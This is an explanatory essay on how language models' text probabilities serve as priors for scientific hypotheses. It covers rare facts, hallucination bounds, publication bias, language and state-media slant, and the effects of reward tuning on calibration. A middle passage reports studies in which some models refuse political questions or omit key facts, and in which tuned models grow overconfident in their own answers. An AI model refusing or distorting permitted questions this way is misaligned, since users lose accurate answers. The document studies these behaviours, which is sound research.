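Misconceptions get too much probability because people write them often. True claims that people seldom write get too little, since a model may see too few statements of such a claim to learn it. Most research on this uses simple facts, such as a poet's birthplace, because researchers can check the answer and count the documents that contain it.

### More documents, better answers

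In *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge*, Kandpal, Deng and colleagues (2022) searched the training text of several open models for documents relevant to trivia questions. For a question about where Dante was born, they counted every document that mentioned both Dante and Florence. They read a sample of 300 counted documents and found that only about 60% contained anything useful for the question, but the count still predicted accuracy well. BLOOM, a model with 176 billion parameters, answered 25% of questions correctly when the count was about ten and over 55% when it was about 10,000.

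People who could see the background text did best on the questions about obscure subjects, which suggests that those questions aren't inherently harder. Kandpal and colleagues also trained a smaller model twice, the second time without any of the documents relevant to a sample of questions. Accuracy fell a lot on questions that had lost many documents and barely changed on those that had lost few, most of which the model had already got wrong. This is good evidence that the model's accuracy comes from the documents themselves.

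Mallen, Asai and colleagues (2022), in *When Not to Trust Language Models*, measured popularity by monthly Wikipedia page views instead. Their dataset, PopQA, has 14,000 questions. On the 4,000 about the least popular subjects, a model with 6 billion parameters scored 15%, one with 20 billion scored 16%, and a version of GPT-3 scored 19%. Larger models did better mainly on questions about popular subjects. When a type of question had only a few common answers, models often gave the most common one, such as "red" for the color of an object.

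Kandpal and colleagues found that larger models were better on rare facts, but accuracy improved slowly with size. They extrapolated that matching people would take over a quintillion parameters, though the figure in their introduction is a quadrillion, so the estimate is rough. More text of the same kind wouldn't help much either. Across five large text collections, the same questions tended to have many or few relevant documents, with rank correlations of 0.87 to 0.97. Averaging the priors of models trained on different collections would therefore probably still neglect the same subjects.

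Both teams got better results by giving the model a relevant passage to read, especially for rare facts. But in Mallen and colleagues' test of GPT-3, retrieval corrected the answer to 17% of questions and replaced a right answer with a wrong one for 10%. The retrieved passage contained the right answer in 88% of the cases where retrieval helped and only 14% of the cases where it hurt.

### Facts that appear only once

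*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) proves a lower bound on how often a base model will get arbitrary facts wrong, meaning facts such as birthdays that nobody can work out from other facts. *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (Kalai and Vempala, 2023) proved an earlier form of the bound.

Suppose the training text contains ten statements of someone's birthday. Five give Einstein's, two give Marie Curie's, and three each give the birthday of a person who appears nowhere else. Alan Turing showed that the share of statements about people who appear only once, here 30%, estimates the probability that the next statement will be about someone new. A model that imitates the text must then state the birthdays of people it has never read about roughly 30% of the time, and nearly all of those birthdays will be wrong.

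The exact result holds with at least 99% probability:

error rate ≥ s − 2/W − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

Here s is the share of statements about people who appear once, W is the number of wrong answers available (364 for a birthday), and N is the number of statements. The last term, δ, measures miscalibration. It is the gap between the model and the training text in the total probability of answers to which the model assigns more than 1/W.

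With ten statements the bound is useless, because the term with N is far above 1. With ten million statements and s at 20%, the error rate is at least 20% − 0.5% − 4.2% − δ, or about 15% − δ. With a billion statements, it is at least about 19% − δ.

The proof assumes that the training text contains no errors and that each fact can be written in only one way. Kalai and colleagues expect even more errors where these assumptions fail. A model that answers "I don't know" to everything escapes the bound, but its δ is large. Training to predict text pushes δ towards zero, so the bound mostly applies to base models. Later training can move a model away from the bound.

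This result applies poorly to theories because they are not arbitrary. A model can infer a good deal about ulcers from what it has read about bacteria and stomach acid. Also, when the question is whether a stated hypothesis is true, there is only one wrong answer, so W is 1, the 2/W term is 2, and the bound becomes vacuous. The result is more relevant to details that a model has to supply itself, such as the effect size in a single obscure study.

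### Rare facts in newer models

Newer models have learned far more rare facts than the 2022 extrapolations would suggest. In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (2026), Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. They counted a fact as stored if the model could supply it when shown the text that precedes it in the article. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 models had stored 95% to 98% of the facts. Without reasoning, though, the strongest models could not reliably recall a quarter to a third of the facts when asked ordinary questions about them.

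A fact's rarity now affects whether a model recalls it much more than whether the model has stored it. The table compares Gemini 3 Pro's performance on facts from the least-viewed and most-viewed fifths of the Wikipedia pages.

| | Least viewed pages | Most viewed pages |
|---|---|---|
| Facts stored | 94.5% | 99.5% |
| Stored facts recalled without reasoning | 63% | 85% |
| Stored facts recalled with reasoning | 83% | 96% |

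Reasoning closes a little under half the gap in recall. Even the least viewed Wikipedia page is more prominent than an unread journal article, so the storage figures probably overstate how much scientific knowledge the models store.

*Blind Men and the Elephant* (Pan, Lu and colleagues, 2026) looked for facts on which sources disagree, starting from web pages that a standard quality filter would remove from training text. For example, some sources give Mother Teresa's birthday as 26 August 1910 and others as the 27th. Kimi K3 did best of the 32 models, giving both accounts on 52% of the 1,094 questions and only one on 45%. Reasoning raised GPT-5.6 Sol's score from 31% to 45% but slightly lowered the scores of the two smallest Qwen3.5 models.

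A model was more likely to recall something about a fact when more pages supported the more common account, and more likely to recall both accounts when more pages supported the rarer one. Pan and colleagues counted pages in a public collection because developers seldom disclose their training text. The rarer account is often a mistake, so someone who only wants Mother Teresa's birthday may not mind losing it. But a prior is supposed to keep the less popular candidates until the data can rule them out.

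Search can fail because no good page exists, or because the model doesn't find or understand it. Huang, Long and colleagues (2026), in *SciHorizon-Gene*, asked 27 models about human genes and found that they were less accurate on little-studied ones. Those genes also had uninformative names, which may explain part of the difference. When given abstracts of relevant papers for questions about gene function, the models listed fewer correct functions on average and more unsupported ones. A model that chooses its own reading may also miss work in small fields. *Who Gets Cited?* (2025) describes large experiments in which models strongly favored highly cited papers when they wrote reference lists.

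### Why a hypothesis is rare

A hypothesis may be rare in text because it is false and nobody defends it, or because it is new, belongs to a small field, or was tested by people who never published. A prior based on how often a hypothesis is mentioned would be low in all these cases, although only falsity is a good reason for a low prior.

Zhang and Evans (2025), in *Language Model Perplexity Predicts Scientific Surprise and Transformative Impact*, studied over 2 million papers published shortly after the training cutoffs of five open models. They measured each abstract's perplexity, which is higher when a model finds the text less probable. High-perplexity papers were over-represented among both the most celebrated and the most discounted work, and reviewers disagreed more about them. Replacing words with synonyms changed the scores only modestly, so phrasing alone did not explain the effect.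 These outcomes record how people received a paper, not whether it was right. Still, if improbable papers are more likely to be either celebrated or discounted, low text probability is a poor reason to reject a hypothesis.

Some researchers nevertheless rank hypotheses this way. *Do LLMs Know a Good Hypothesis When They See One?* (2026) gives a model the background to a research question and scores each of 16 candidate hypotheses by how confidently the model predicts its tokens. Ranking by this score worked better than asking a model to judge the candidates. The 15 wrong candidates were plausible alternatives, so the test shows that the score can be informative among hypotheses that all fit the background. It doesn't show whether the score underrates a correct hypothesis that fits the background badly.

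Models are also bad at judging which hypotheses are new, so a builder can't easily correct for low priors on new hypotheses by asking the model to identify them. In *Is this Idea Novel?* (2026), the best-performing model, GPT-5, scored only 17.2 out of 100 at matching human ratings of novelty, and models tended to avoid the extreme ratings.

### Two mechanisms with the same evidence

Suppose a kidney disease has two proposed mechanisms, an immune reaction studied by a large field and a faulty salt channel studied by a handful of laboratories. Each mechanism has three independent studies behind it, and each study favors its mechanism by 4 to 1. If the mechanisms were equally probable before the studies, they should be equally probable after them. These figures are invented to compare different ways of counting the evidence.

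| | Immune reaction | Salt channel | Resulting odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Papers that mention it | 900 | 9 | 100 to 1 for the immune reaction |
| Share of its field's papers | 1% of 90,000 | 10% of 90 | 10 to 1 for the salt channel |
| Independent studies | 3 | 3 | Even |

A prior proportional to mentions puts the salt channel almost seven bits behind the immune reaction. Four new studies, each favoring the salt channel by 4 to 1, would put it ahead, but that would take eight years if the small field produces one every two years. Dividing mentions by the size of the field overcorrects, because it favors a mechanism just for being in a small field.

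The 900 papers are some evidence for the mechanism if they include tests of it, because it has then had more chances to fail, but not if they all cite the same three studies. The size of a field is also weak evidence, because scientists don't choose what to study according to what is true. *LitGene*, a paper on representing genes from text, notes that researchers focus on a small subset of genes even though sequencing has revealed many others linked to disease.

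*Survey and improvement strategies for gene prioritization with large language models* (Neeley, Qi and colleagues, 2025) provides some direct evidence of this bias. Given the symptoms of a patient with a rare genetic disease, models ranked 5, 25 or 50 candidate genes, one of which was the known cause. The models leaned towards well-studied genes. In a preprint of the same study, genes with more entries in ClinVar, a public database of genetic variants, tended to rank higher. Neeley and colleagues got better rankings from GPT-3.5 by repeatedly splitting the list into random groups of five and averaging each gene's scores. These models are several generations old, and a well-studied gene may sometimes deserve its higher rank because researchers have found more diseases that it causes.

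### Results that nobody published

Journals and researchers tend to publish positive results and leave null results, where a study finds no effect, unpublished. This publication bias keeps many true claims of the form "this drug does nothing" out of the training text.

Suppose 20 laboratories test a drug for ulcers. Each has an 80% chance of a positive result if the drug works and a 5% chance if it doesn't. One laboratory gets a positive result and publishes it, while the other 19 get negative results and publish nothing. A reader who takes the paper at face value would calculate a likelihood ratio of 0.80 / 0.05, or 16 to 1 in favor of the drug. But even if the drug were useless, there would be a 64% chance that at least one of the 20 laboratories got a positive result. A reader who knows that 20 laboratories tried, but not what the others found, should treat the existence of a positive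 paper as a likelihood ratio of only about 1.6 to 1. With all 20 results, the likelihood ratio would be hundreds of billions to one against the drug.

The published record used to train a model would contain one claim that the drug works and no denials. *Dead Science Walking* (Chauhan, 2026) estimates a "null result gap", a measure of how far the literature under-represents null findings, at about 0.60 in drug discovery, 0.56 in psychology and 0.35 in cancer biology. These are rough estimates for whole literatures and don't measure any model's prior.

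*LLMs Have Made Failure Worth Publishing* (2026) proposes giving models only the information available at the start of 200 to 500 completed clinical trials, asking for each trial's probability of success, and comparing the answers with the outcomes. The paper predicts that models will be too optimistic about the trials that failed. The trials would need to have finished after the models' training cutoffs, because otherwise the models might remember the results.

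### Low probability and absence

Enough evidence can overcome a very low prior, but it can't raise the probability of a hypothesis that is missing from the list of candidates, such as one that Domke's random draws never produce. More data can even make a system more confident in a false theory. Suppose the list includes stress and diet as equally likely causes of ulcers but omits bacteria, and each study's results are twice as probable under diet as under stress. After ten studies the odds are about 1,000 to 1 for diet, and a system that assumes its list is complete will be over 99.9% sure that diet is the cause.

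Models often leave out the correct answer when they have to come up with the candidates themselves. *Assessing the utility of large language models for phenotype-driven gene prioritization* tested models that named the genes likely to have caused a patient's disease. With one prompt, GPT-4 never named 88 of the 165 genes that were the true cause in at least one patient. It put the gene *FOXG1* in its top ten in 22% of all experiments, although that gene was never the cause. Neeley and colleagues avoided this problem by including the true gene in every list they gave their models, which could then rank it too low but not leave it out.

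Models also recognize facts that they fail to produce. Calderon and colleagues asked some questions in reverse, for example which band played its first gig at a certain club instead of where the band first played. Most models answered the reverse questions less accurately when unaided, but not when they could choose from several options. A model may therefore give a reasonable score to a rare hypothesis it would never have proposed, so it helps to take candidates from other sources too. This is easy for genes, because databases list them all. Nobody has a list of all possible mechanisms, and radically new theories are the hardest to include because no one has written them down yet.

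## Cultural, linguistic and political slant in judgments of plausibility

A claim can be rare in one language and common in another. Russia has an annual holiday celebrating Alexander Popov as the inventor of the radio, while Italians credit Guglielmo Marconi. If a model is trained on text from both countries, the probability it gives each claim depends on how much of the text came from each country and on the language of the question.

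Early studies of slant mostly concerned opinions. Santurkar and colleagues (2023) found that models' default opinions matched those of particular populations, and Tao and colleagues (2024) found that models' cultural values resembled those of wealthy English-speaking societies. These results don't directly bear on a prior over theories, which needs claims that can be true or false, but models also learn facts from the same lopsided training text.

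### Who writes the training text

W3Techs' *Historical trends in the usage statistics of content languages for websites* puts English at 49.5% of websites in August 2026, followed by Spanish at 6.0% and German at 5.9%. English usually makes up nearly half of each month's Common Crawl, the public collection of web pages that many developers start from, according to *Selecting Language Models for Social Science* (2026). Much of the English text is American. C4, a filtered English collection, leans heavily towards Wikipedia, patents and US news, according to *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026).

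Developers then filter the pages, which changes the mix. *AboutMe* (Lucy, Gururangan and colleagues, 2024) applied ten common filters to pages from 10.3 million websites whose owners had described themselves. Although all the pages had already passed a check for being in English, one filter that detects English was 2.4 times as likely to remove a page from Eastern Asia as one from Northern Europe. Some of the removed pages mixed languages, and others only contained foreign names. Asian pages still got the lowest scores from the language filters after Lucy and colleagues controlled for topic and length. Filters meant to detect quality favored pages that resembled their reference text, so the ones trained on pages that Reddit or Wikipedia links to favored news sites.

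None of these filters checks whether a claim is true. If a hospital in Seoul and one in Stockholm both describe the same ulcer trial on their English websites, the Seoul page is more likely to disappear before training starts. (Lucy and colleagues tested each filter separately, and developers usually combine several, so the total effect on any one model is unknown.)

### State-controlled media

Li, Haider and colleagues (*The World as Viewed by 136 Countries*, 2026) searched FineWeb, an open collection of filtered web pages, for articles from state media, including independent public broadcasters such as the BBC. Outlets under government editorial control accounted for 39% of the English state-media pages in 2013 and 93% in 2025.

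That increase looks like a flood of propaganda, but state media's share of all English pages fell over the same period, from 0.36% to 0.19%. Multiplying the two sets of figures gives this:

| Share of all English pages | 2013 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Controlled state media | 0.14% | 0.18% |
| Independent state media | 0.22% | 0.01% |

The presence of government-controlled outlets barely increased, while independent outlets almost disappeared. The audit attributes the sharpest change, which began in late 2024, to publishers blocking web crawlers. It applies 2025 labels of government control to every year, but using the 2022 labels gives a similar rise, from 33% to 82%.

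The proportions are much larger in languages with little text online. State media supply 17.8% of the Uyghur pages, and government-controlled outlets supply 58.5% of those, or about a tenth of all Uyghur web text in the collection.

Counting pages by website misses text copied from one site to another. Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *State media control influences large language models*, searched 189 million Chinese pages in CulturaX, another open training collection, for long passages shared with news articles that the Chinese state had scripted or selected. They found matches in 1.64% of the pages, about 41 times the number of pages from Chinese Wikipedia. The share was between 3% and 24% among pages that mentioned particular political leaders or institutions. Only 12% of the matching pages came from known government or news sites, so a model builder who gave less weight to official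 sites would miss most of this text. Copies of one script add no evidence for its claims, as in the earlier example of sixty pages against forty, but they do raise the claims' text probability.

Waight and colleagues further trained Llama 2 13B, an older open model, on Chinese news scripted by the state. After only 6,400 articles, the model's answers in Chinese to questions about China's politics were more favorable to the government than the original model's nearly 80% of the time. Other state-controlled news on the same topics and dates had a smaller effect, as did random Chinese web pages. The original model answered that China is an autocratic country. After 64,000 scripted articles, the model answered that it is not, and called it a democracy. The effect was strongest in Chinese and spread most to languages that share written characters with it, such as Japanese.

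Commercial models show a similar pattern. Nine research assistants compared GPT-3.5's Chinese and English answers to the same questions about China, without knowing which was which. They judged the Chinese answer more favorable to the government 75.3% of the time, compared with about 50% for questions that weren't about China. Larger models had a bigger gap between languages. When another model did the judging, it rated the Chinese answer more favorable 84.0% of the time for GPT-4o and 72.6% for GPT-3.5. Across 37 countries that are each home to most speakers of their main language, models answering in that language tended to be more favorable to the government where the press was less free.

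These experiments measure tone better than error, because a favorable answer can be true. They matter most for a prior when a government has a stake in an empirical claim. In early 2020, as *DeepSeek for healthcare* recounts, Chinese authorities reported no clear evidence of human-to-human transmission of the new coronavirus while restricting health workers from sharing evidence of it. A model trained only on official reports from those weeks would probably have given human-to-human transmission too low a prior.

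Censorship weakens the evidence in text even when nobody copies anything. If writers risk prosecution for denying a claim, they will assert it or keep quiet whether or not it is true, so their assertions have a likelihood ratio close to 1. *TildeOpen LLM* (2026) uses a similar argument to justify extra filtering of Russian-language pages, on the grounds that some of the agreement in them reflects laws against expressing other views. Such a filter depends on the developer's judgment of which agreement is forced.

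### The same question in several languages

Guey, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Same question, different history*, asked eleven Chinese, American and European models about 21 disputed inventions in twelve languages. Popov appeared in 85% of answers to Russian questions about the radio and in about half of the answers in other languages. Bi Sheng, who printed with movable type in China four centuries before Gutenberg, appeared 19 percentage points more often when the question was in Chinese. Marconi and the leading English-speaking claimants appeared in 98% to 100% of answers in every language.

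Across all the disputes, asking in a claimant's national language multiplied the odds that an answer named that claimant by 1.80 (a little under one bit), after adjusting for factors such as the length of the answer. The effect was larger for claimants with more holidays, statues and banknotes in their honor, although these honors are not evidence of who made the invention. Answers that named a claimant did not necessarily credit them with the invention. Most answers presented the matter as disputed, and only 4.6% gave a single inventor without mentioning any rival.

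The differences also appear in numerical estimates. In an older test, Steinert and Kazenwadel (2025, *How user language affects conflict fatality estimates in ChatGPT*) asked GPT-3.5 how many people had died in particular Israeli and Turkish airstrikes. Its estimates were about 34% lower when the question was in the attacker's language than when it was in the targeted group's language.

The largest comparison for medicine is Garg and Fetzer's *How much does context affect the accuracy of AI health advice?* (2025). They took 1,975 claims about food and health that British or EU regulators had authorised, translated them into 20 other languages, and asked seven models whether the evidence supported each one. The models accepted about 97% of the claims in English, slightly more in Portuguese, and about 89% in Persian. Every claim was true by the regulators' standard, so the study doesn't measure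 how often models accept false claims.

The strength of a model's verdict as evidence depends heavily on the missing number, the rate at which the model accepts false claims. Suppose a hypothesis about a supplement for ulcers starts at even odds, and a model accepts 97% of true claims in English and 89% in Persian. The table gives the odds after each verdict under three invented assumptions about how often the model accepts false claims.

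| Language and share of false claims accepted | After "supported" | After "unsupported" |
|---|---|---|
| English, 30% | 3.2 to 1 for | 23 to 1 against |
| Persian, 30% | 3.0 to 1 for | 6.4 to 1 against |
| Persian, 10% | 8.9 to 1 for | 8.2 to 1 against |

If the model accepts 30% of false claims in both languages, and it accepts this hypothesis in English but rejects it in Persian, switching from English to Persian moves the odds from 3.2 to 1 for the hypothesis to 6.4 to 1 against it. That is a factor of about 21, more than two of the 4 to 1 studies in the ulcer example would provide together. In the last row, the model accepts fewer claims in Persian, both true and false, and acceptance in Persian is then better evidence than acceptance in English.

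Language can change how sceptical a model is. When *MedFact* (2025) translated Chinese medical texts into English, Gemini 2.5 Pro and the Chinese model Doubao both flagged errors more readily. Gemini's combined score for catching errors without raising false alarms rose from 0.62 to 0.67, while Doubao's false alarms increased. A builder therefore needs the rates of missed errors and false alarms in each language before comparing verdicts across languages.

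### Where the developer is based, and party politics

A model's country of origin can affect its answers more than the language of the question does. In *Political censorship in large language models originating from China*, Pan and Xu (2026) put 145 questions about Chinese politics to nine models from 2023 and 2025. Refusal rates differed much more between Chinese and American models than between questions asked in Chinese and in English. In Chinese, DeepSeek refused about 36% of the questions and Baidu's Ernie Bot 32%, while the American models refused between 0% and 2.8%. About 22% of DeepSeek's answers left out the key facts entirely, compared with 6% to 10% for the American models. One Chinese model described Liu Xiaobo, the imprisoned Nobel Peace Prize laureate, as a Japanese scientist.

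The Chinese models refused far fewer questions on less sensitive topics, which suggests that regulation, and developers' tuning to comply with it, explains much of the gap. For someone building a system that uses these probabilities, a refusal is worse than a low probability, because software that discards refusals removes the hypothesis from the list of candidates.

*Large language models reflect the ideology of their creators* points out that a developer's region and a model's main language usually go together, so their effects are hard to separate. Asking models about disputed history in many languages is a partial check. *A Cross-Lingual Analysis of Bias in Large Language Models Using Romanian History* (2025) compared each language's usual answer with the overall consensus of the models. All the languages nearly agreed about Ottoman rule and the Holocaust in Romania, but some diverged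 on two empirical questions with a national stake in the answer. Russian agreed with the consensus at a rate of only 0.31 on whether today's Romanians descend continuously from the people of Roman Dacia, and Hungarian at 0.38 on the historical population of Transylvania, which Hungary and Romania have both claimed.

Slant can also follow party lines within one country. In a German test of factual questions about political parties, *Can LLMs Ground when they (Don't) Know* (2025) found that ChatGPT disproportionately rejected statements about the far-right AfD, even when it lacked the knowledge to judge them. When questions contained a false assumption, models corrected it more often for parties at both ends of the political spectrum, although they knew about as much about the other parties. A rejection that doesn't depend on knowledge works like a low prior on any claim that mentions the party,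 so it will sometimes be right but adds no information about the particular claim.

### Prestige and country in judgments of research

A prompt that gives a finding's source may lead the model to judge the source. *Institutional Prestige as Geographic Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) asked models to score candidates who were identical except for details such as whether their degree came from MIT or the Universidad de Guayaquil in Ecuador. One experiment varied the institution's prestige separately from its country. Another varied institutional and journal prestige, and journal prestige had the larger effect. *Prestige over merit* (2025), an audit of peer review by models, also found that their output differed significantly with institutional prestige.

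These experiments compared researchers, and a model may treat claims differently. A direct test would attribute the same trial result to a hospital in Boston and to one in Nairobi, then compare the model's probabilities that the result is true.

Some discount for a less selective journal can be justified. If 60% of findings in prestigious journals hold up and 50% of those elsewhere do, the journal's name should change the odds by a factor of 1.5, or about 0.6 bits. A model whose odds shift by two bits when the name changes is adjusting too much. Without replication rates for the journals in question, nobody can tell how much of a discount is justified. A discount based on country is even harder to justify when the prompt already describes the study's methods.

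Models can also misjudge research because of how researchers write. Garg and Fetzer tested their seven models on 9,088 public-health claims already fact-checked by journalists. The models were most accurate on claims from Fox News and the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), and least accurate on abstracts from *Nature*. Garg and Fetzer suspect that *Nature*'s paywall keeps its prose out of training text, and that a long sentence with several cautious findings is harder to judge than a statement such as "The CDC says ...". Careful scientific wording may therefore put scientists' hypotheses at a disadvantage, in any language.

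### Problems with measuring slant

Many tests of slant make a model choose between fixed answers, and its choice can reflect the format of the question. For example, a model that tends to answer "yes" in Spanish will seem to favor the bacterial theory of ulcers if asked whether bacteria cause most of them, but the stress theory if asked whether stress does. *Mapping Geopolitical Bias in 11 Large Language Models* (2025) worded its questions about US–China tensions so that a habit of agreeing would cancel out. All eleven models still gave more pro-China answers in Mandarin than in English. The study also used Portuguese to check whether any language other than English would have the same effect.

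Open-ended questions don't limit a model to fixed options, but the results can be noisy. *Inference-Time Steering for Cross-Lingual Factual Consistency in LLMs* (2026) let four models answer freely, drew ten answers at each of two temperatures, and found large instability between languages. With ten draws, the share of any one answer has a standard error of up to 16 percentage points, so two languages with identical underlying probabilities would often give visibly different shares.

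Another useful control is to change the names and keep the facts. *Geopolitical biases in LLMs* (2025) swapped the countries in descriptions of historical conflicts. This tests whether a model's verdict depends on a country's name rather than on what the country did. The same swap would work for the hospitals in Boston and Nairobi.

A model that is always right gives the same answer in every language, but a model can also repeat one mistake in all of them. Agreement between languages is still an attractive target for builders because they can measure it without knowing the truth. *When Trivia Is Not Trivial* (2026) put the same questions to 30 models in six languages and found that larger models were more accurate but often still uneven across languages. To distinguish agreement from accuracy, *Cross-Lingual Exploration for Parametric Knowledge* (2026) compares agreement separately for pairs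 of answers that are both right, both wrong or split. Training can also improve one without the other. On *PolyFact* (von Rad, Arts and colleagues, 2026), a dataset of 60,000 facts in 12 languages, ordinary training on correct answers gave the best accuracy on questions like the training ones but not the best consistency.

Some measures also favor one language because of how they are defined. *Fair Fact-Checking* (2026) defines consistency as the share of claims judged correctly in English that the model also judges correctly in another language. A claim that the model judges correctly only in Persian can't raise Persian's score, even though asking in Persian would help with that claim.

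When two groups disagree, researchers often judge between them using a third source, whose reliability also needs checking. In their state-media audit, Li, Haider and colleagues gave four 2024 models articles to read before asking which country owns each of 251 disputed territories, and measured factual accuracy as agreement with Wikipedia. As expected under that measure, reading Wikipedia improved the score in seven of eight settings. Reading state media lowered it in eight of sixteen settings and left it unchanged in six. Pooling the media of all the rival countries made answers more consistent across languages but gave the lowest agreement with Wikipedia. Steinert and Kazenwadel compared GPT-3.5's death tolls for Israeli airstrikes with Arabic news reports and found its estimates higher than the reported figures in both Hebrew and Arabic. By that standard, the estimates in Hebrew, the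 attacker's language, were more accurate, though the researchers note that news reports tend to undercount violence in wars.

### When a slant reflects real evidence

Text in a local language can contain evidence that never reached English. Doctors write about the diseases they see, and reporters who write in the language of a bombed town may know more about the deaths there. Guey and colleagues got more mentions of Bi Sheng when they prompted in Chinese, which arguably improved the answers. Sometimes the correct answer differs by country. Waight and colleagues looked at 41 national vaccine schedules, and a model that gives different ages for the same vaccine in Danish and Thai may be right both times. The builder should then name the country in the prompt, because the Danish and Thai questions are about different hypotheses.

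*Language Shapes Mental Health Evaluations in Large Language Models* (2026) had two models estimate the severity of mental-health problems from text and compared the estimates with the true levels. Chinese prompts produced lower estimates than English prompts across the severity range. This helps where the English estimate was too high and hurts where it was too low, so only the comparison with the true levels can show whether the shift is an improvement.

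For theories, the equivalent test uses claims that were open when the model's training text ended and that trials have settled since. A builder asks for a probability in each language and charges each answer a penalty:

penalty in bits = −log₂(probability given to what turned out to be the case)

Suppose a model gives the hypothesis that a herbal extract heals ulcers a probability of 20% in English and 50% in Chinese. The odds differ by a factor of four, or two bits, so one study favoring the extract by 4 to 1 would raise the English figure to 50% and the Chinese one to 80%. To find out which prior to trust, a researcher could collect 100 settled claims about herbal remedies to which the model gave the same pair of probabilities, and count how many are true.

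| Claims that proved true | Average penalty, English (20%) | Average penalty, Chinese (50%) |
|---|---|---|
| 20 of 100 | 0.72 | 1.00 |
| 35 of 100 | 1.02 | 1.00 |
| 50 of 100 | 1.32 | 1.00 |

If 20 claims proved true, the Chinese text was too favorable to herbal remedies, and if 50 did, the English text was too unfavorable. If 35 did, the two languages have almost the same penalty, and assigning every claim a probability of 35% would have done better than either, with a penalty of 0.93.

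The test only works if the people who settle the claims don't share the slant the builder wants to measure. If English-speaking reviewers decided which remedies had worked, partly from English-language journals, the score would favor English regardless of which remedies actually worked. Trials that state in advance what result would count as success reduce this bias. A result for herbal remedies wouldn't carry over to casualty figures or the history of Transylvania, so the builder has to repeat the scoring for each subject.

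## Base models and instruction-tuned models as sources of priors

The Chinese models that refused questions about politics did so largely because of training they received after learning to predict text. Every chat model goes through such later training, which changes the probabilities that a builder would use as a prior.

Pretraining on text produces a base model, and the probability it assigns to a theory reflects what people would write. Developers then usually train the model on examples of good answers to instructions (supervised fine-tuning), and after that on rewards. The rewards may come from human raters or from a second model that predicts their ratings. In newer training on mathematics and code, they often come from a program that checks whether the answer is right.

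### How a reward changes the odds

If developers maximised the reward and nothing else, the best possible model would put all its probability on the highest-scoring text, as Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022) point out in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*. Developers therefore often subtract a penalty for moving away from the base model, and a number β sets how heavy the penalty is. The optimum is then

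P_tuned(text) = P_base(text) × exp(reward / β) / Z

where Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. It cancels when we compare two texts:

tuned odds = base odds × exp(reward difference / β)

Suppose a base model gives "Bacteria cause ulcers" and "Stress causes ulcers" the same probability. Raters score the stress answer 2 points higher, perhaps because it fits with friendly advice about relaxing, and β is 0.5. Tuning then moves the odds to exp(4), or about 55 to 1, in favor of stress, without any new evidence about ulcers. It would take three studies that each favor the bacterial theory 4 to 1 to make it the more probable one again.

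The formula has the form of Bayes' rule, with exp(reward / β) in place of the likelihood. Korbak and colleagues interpret it this way, treating the reward as evidence about what kind of text the developers want. This interpretation makes sense for building a chatbot, but a rater's preferences are not evidence about whether a scientific theory is true. *Unifying ICL, SFT, KL-Regularized RL Through a Bayesian Lens* (2026) notes that the same formula covers rewards for correct answers. Those rewards do carry information about truth, but only for questions with known answers, which excludes unsettled theories.

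Real training only approximates this optimum, but *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* (2026) similarly describes the process as redistributing probability within the pretrained distribution. If the base model gives a theory almost no probability, the theory needs a very large reward to become probable.

Raters also like familiar text. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, took 6,874 pairs of answers that raters had marked as equally correct, and found that the raters tended to call the answer with the higher base-model probability more helpful. If the reward includes a term α × log P_base, the optimum becomes

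P_tuned(text) ∝ P_base(text)^γ × exp(remaining reward / β), with γ = 1 + α/β

They estimated α at 0.57 with one base model and 0.65 with another. If α and β are both 0.5, to keep the numbers round, γ is 2 and the odds are squared. The stress sentence that was 32 times more probable as text becomes 1,024 times more probable, so the bacterial theory starts ten bits behind instead of five. (Zhang and colleagues measured probability per token, so their estimates don't plug directly into whole sentences. The direction of the effect is better supported than its size.)

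### Calibration before and after tuning

A model is calibrated if, for example, the answers it assigns a 70% probability are right 70% of the time. According to OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), the GPT-4 base model was highly calibrated on multiple-choice exam questions, and later training significantly reduced its calibration.

*Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues, 2025) offers an explanation for why base models can be well calibrated when models trained on rewards are not. Suppose a base model gives its most likely answer a probability of 70% on a set of questions where that answer is right only 60% of the time. Lowering the probability would improve the model's text predictions, so pretraining should already have made that change. This argument holds only if the model can predict which answer it will give before it starts writing. Training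 on rewards doesn't penalise the error in the same way, so it doesn't remove it.

The tests covered over 650 combinations of model, dataset and answer style, with 50 answers drawn per question and grouped by meaning. Base models that answered directly were nearly always well calibrated, even those with under a billion parameters. Many tuned models were overconfident. In one family built on Mistral 7B, supervised fine-tuning harmed calibration only a little, but later preference training harmed it a lot.

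This favors base models, but "right" here means matching the answer in the data, which may not be true for a disputed theory.

Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026) separated the effect of tuning from the effect of the chat format in *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*. The table shows the average gap between probability and accuracy on exam questions, in percentage points.

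| Model | Base | Tuned, plain prompt | Tuned, chat format |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 5.7 | 8.0 | 10.9 |
| Qwen3 30B | 4.0 | 11.3 | 13.7 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 10.3 | 22.3 | 24.5 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 6.2 | 38.4 | 42.1 |
| Average of all six models | 6.2 | 19.3 | 22.0 |

Tuning raised accuracy by 3.7 points on average, but the tuned models gave worse probabilities. They were also 16 to 27 points more confident in an answer, depending on the readout, when the prompt presented it as their own. A system that proposes a theory and then rates it in the same conversation will probably rate it too highly.

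The evidence is mixed. *Revisiting Uncertainty Estimation and Calibration of Large Language Models* (2025) found that tuned Qwen3 models were better calibrated than their base versions at every size and by all three of its methods. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues found the opposite for two Qwen3 models, so the disagreement can't be due to model family and probably comes from different prompts or questions. *Epidemiology of Large Language Models* (2025), which tested what models know about real populations, also found that tuned models did as well as or better than base models, though all of them did poorly.

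### One answer instead of many

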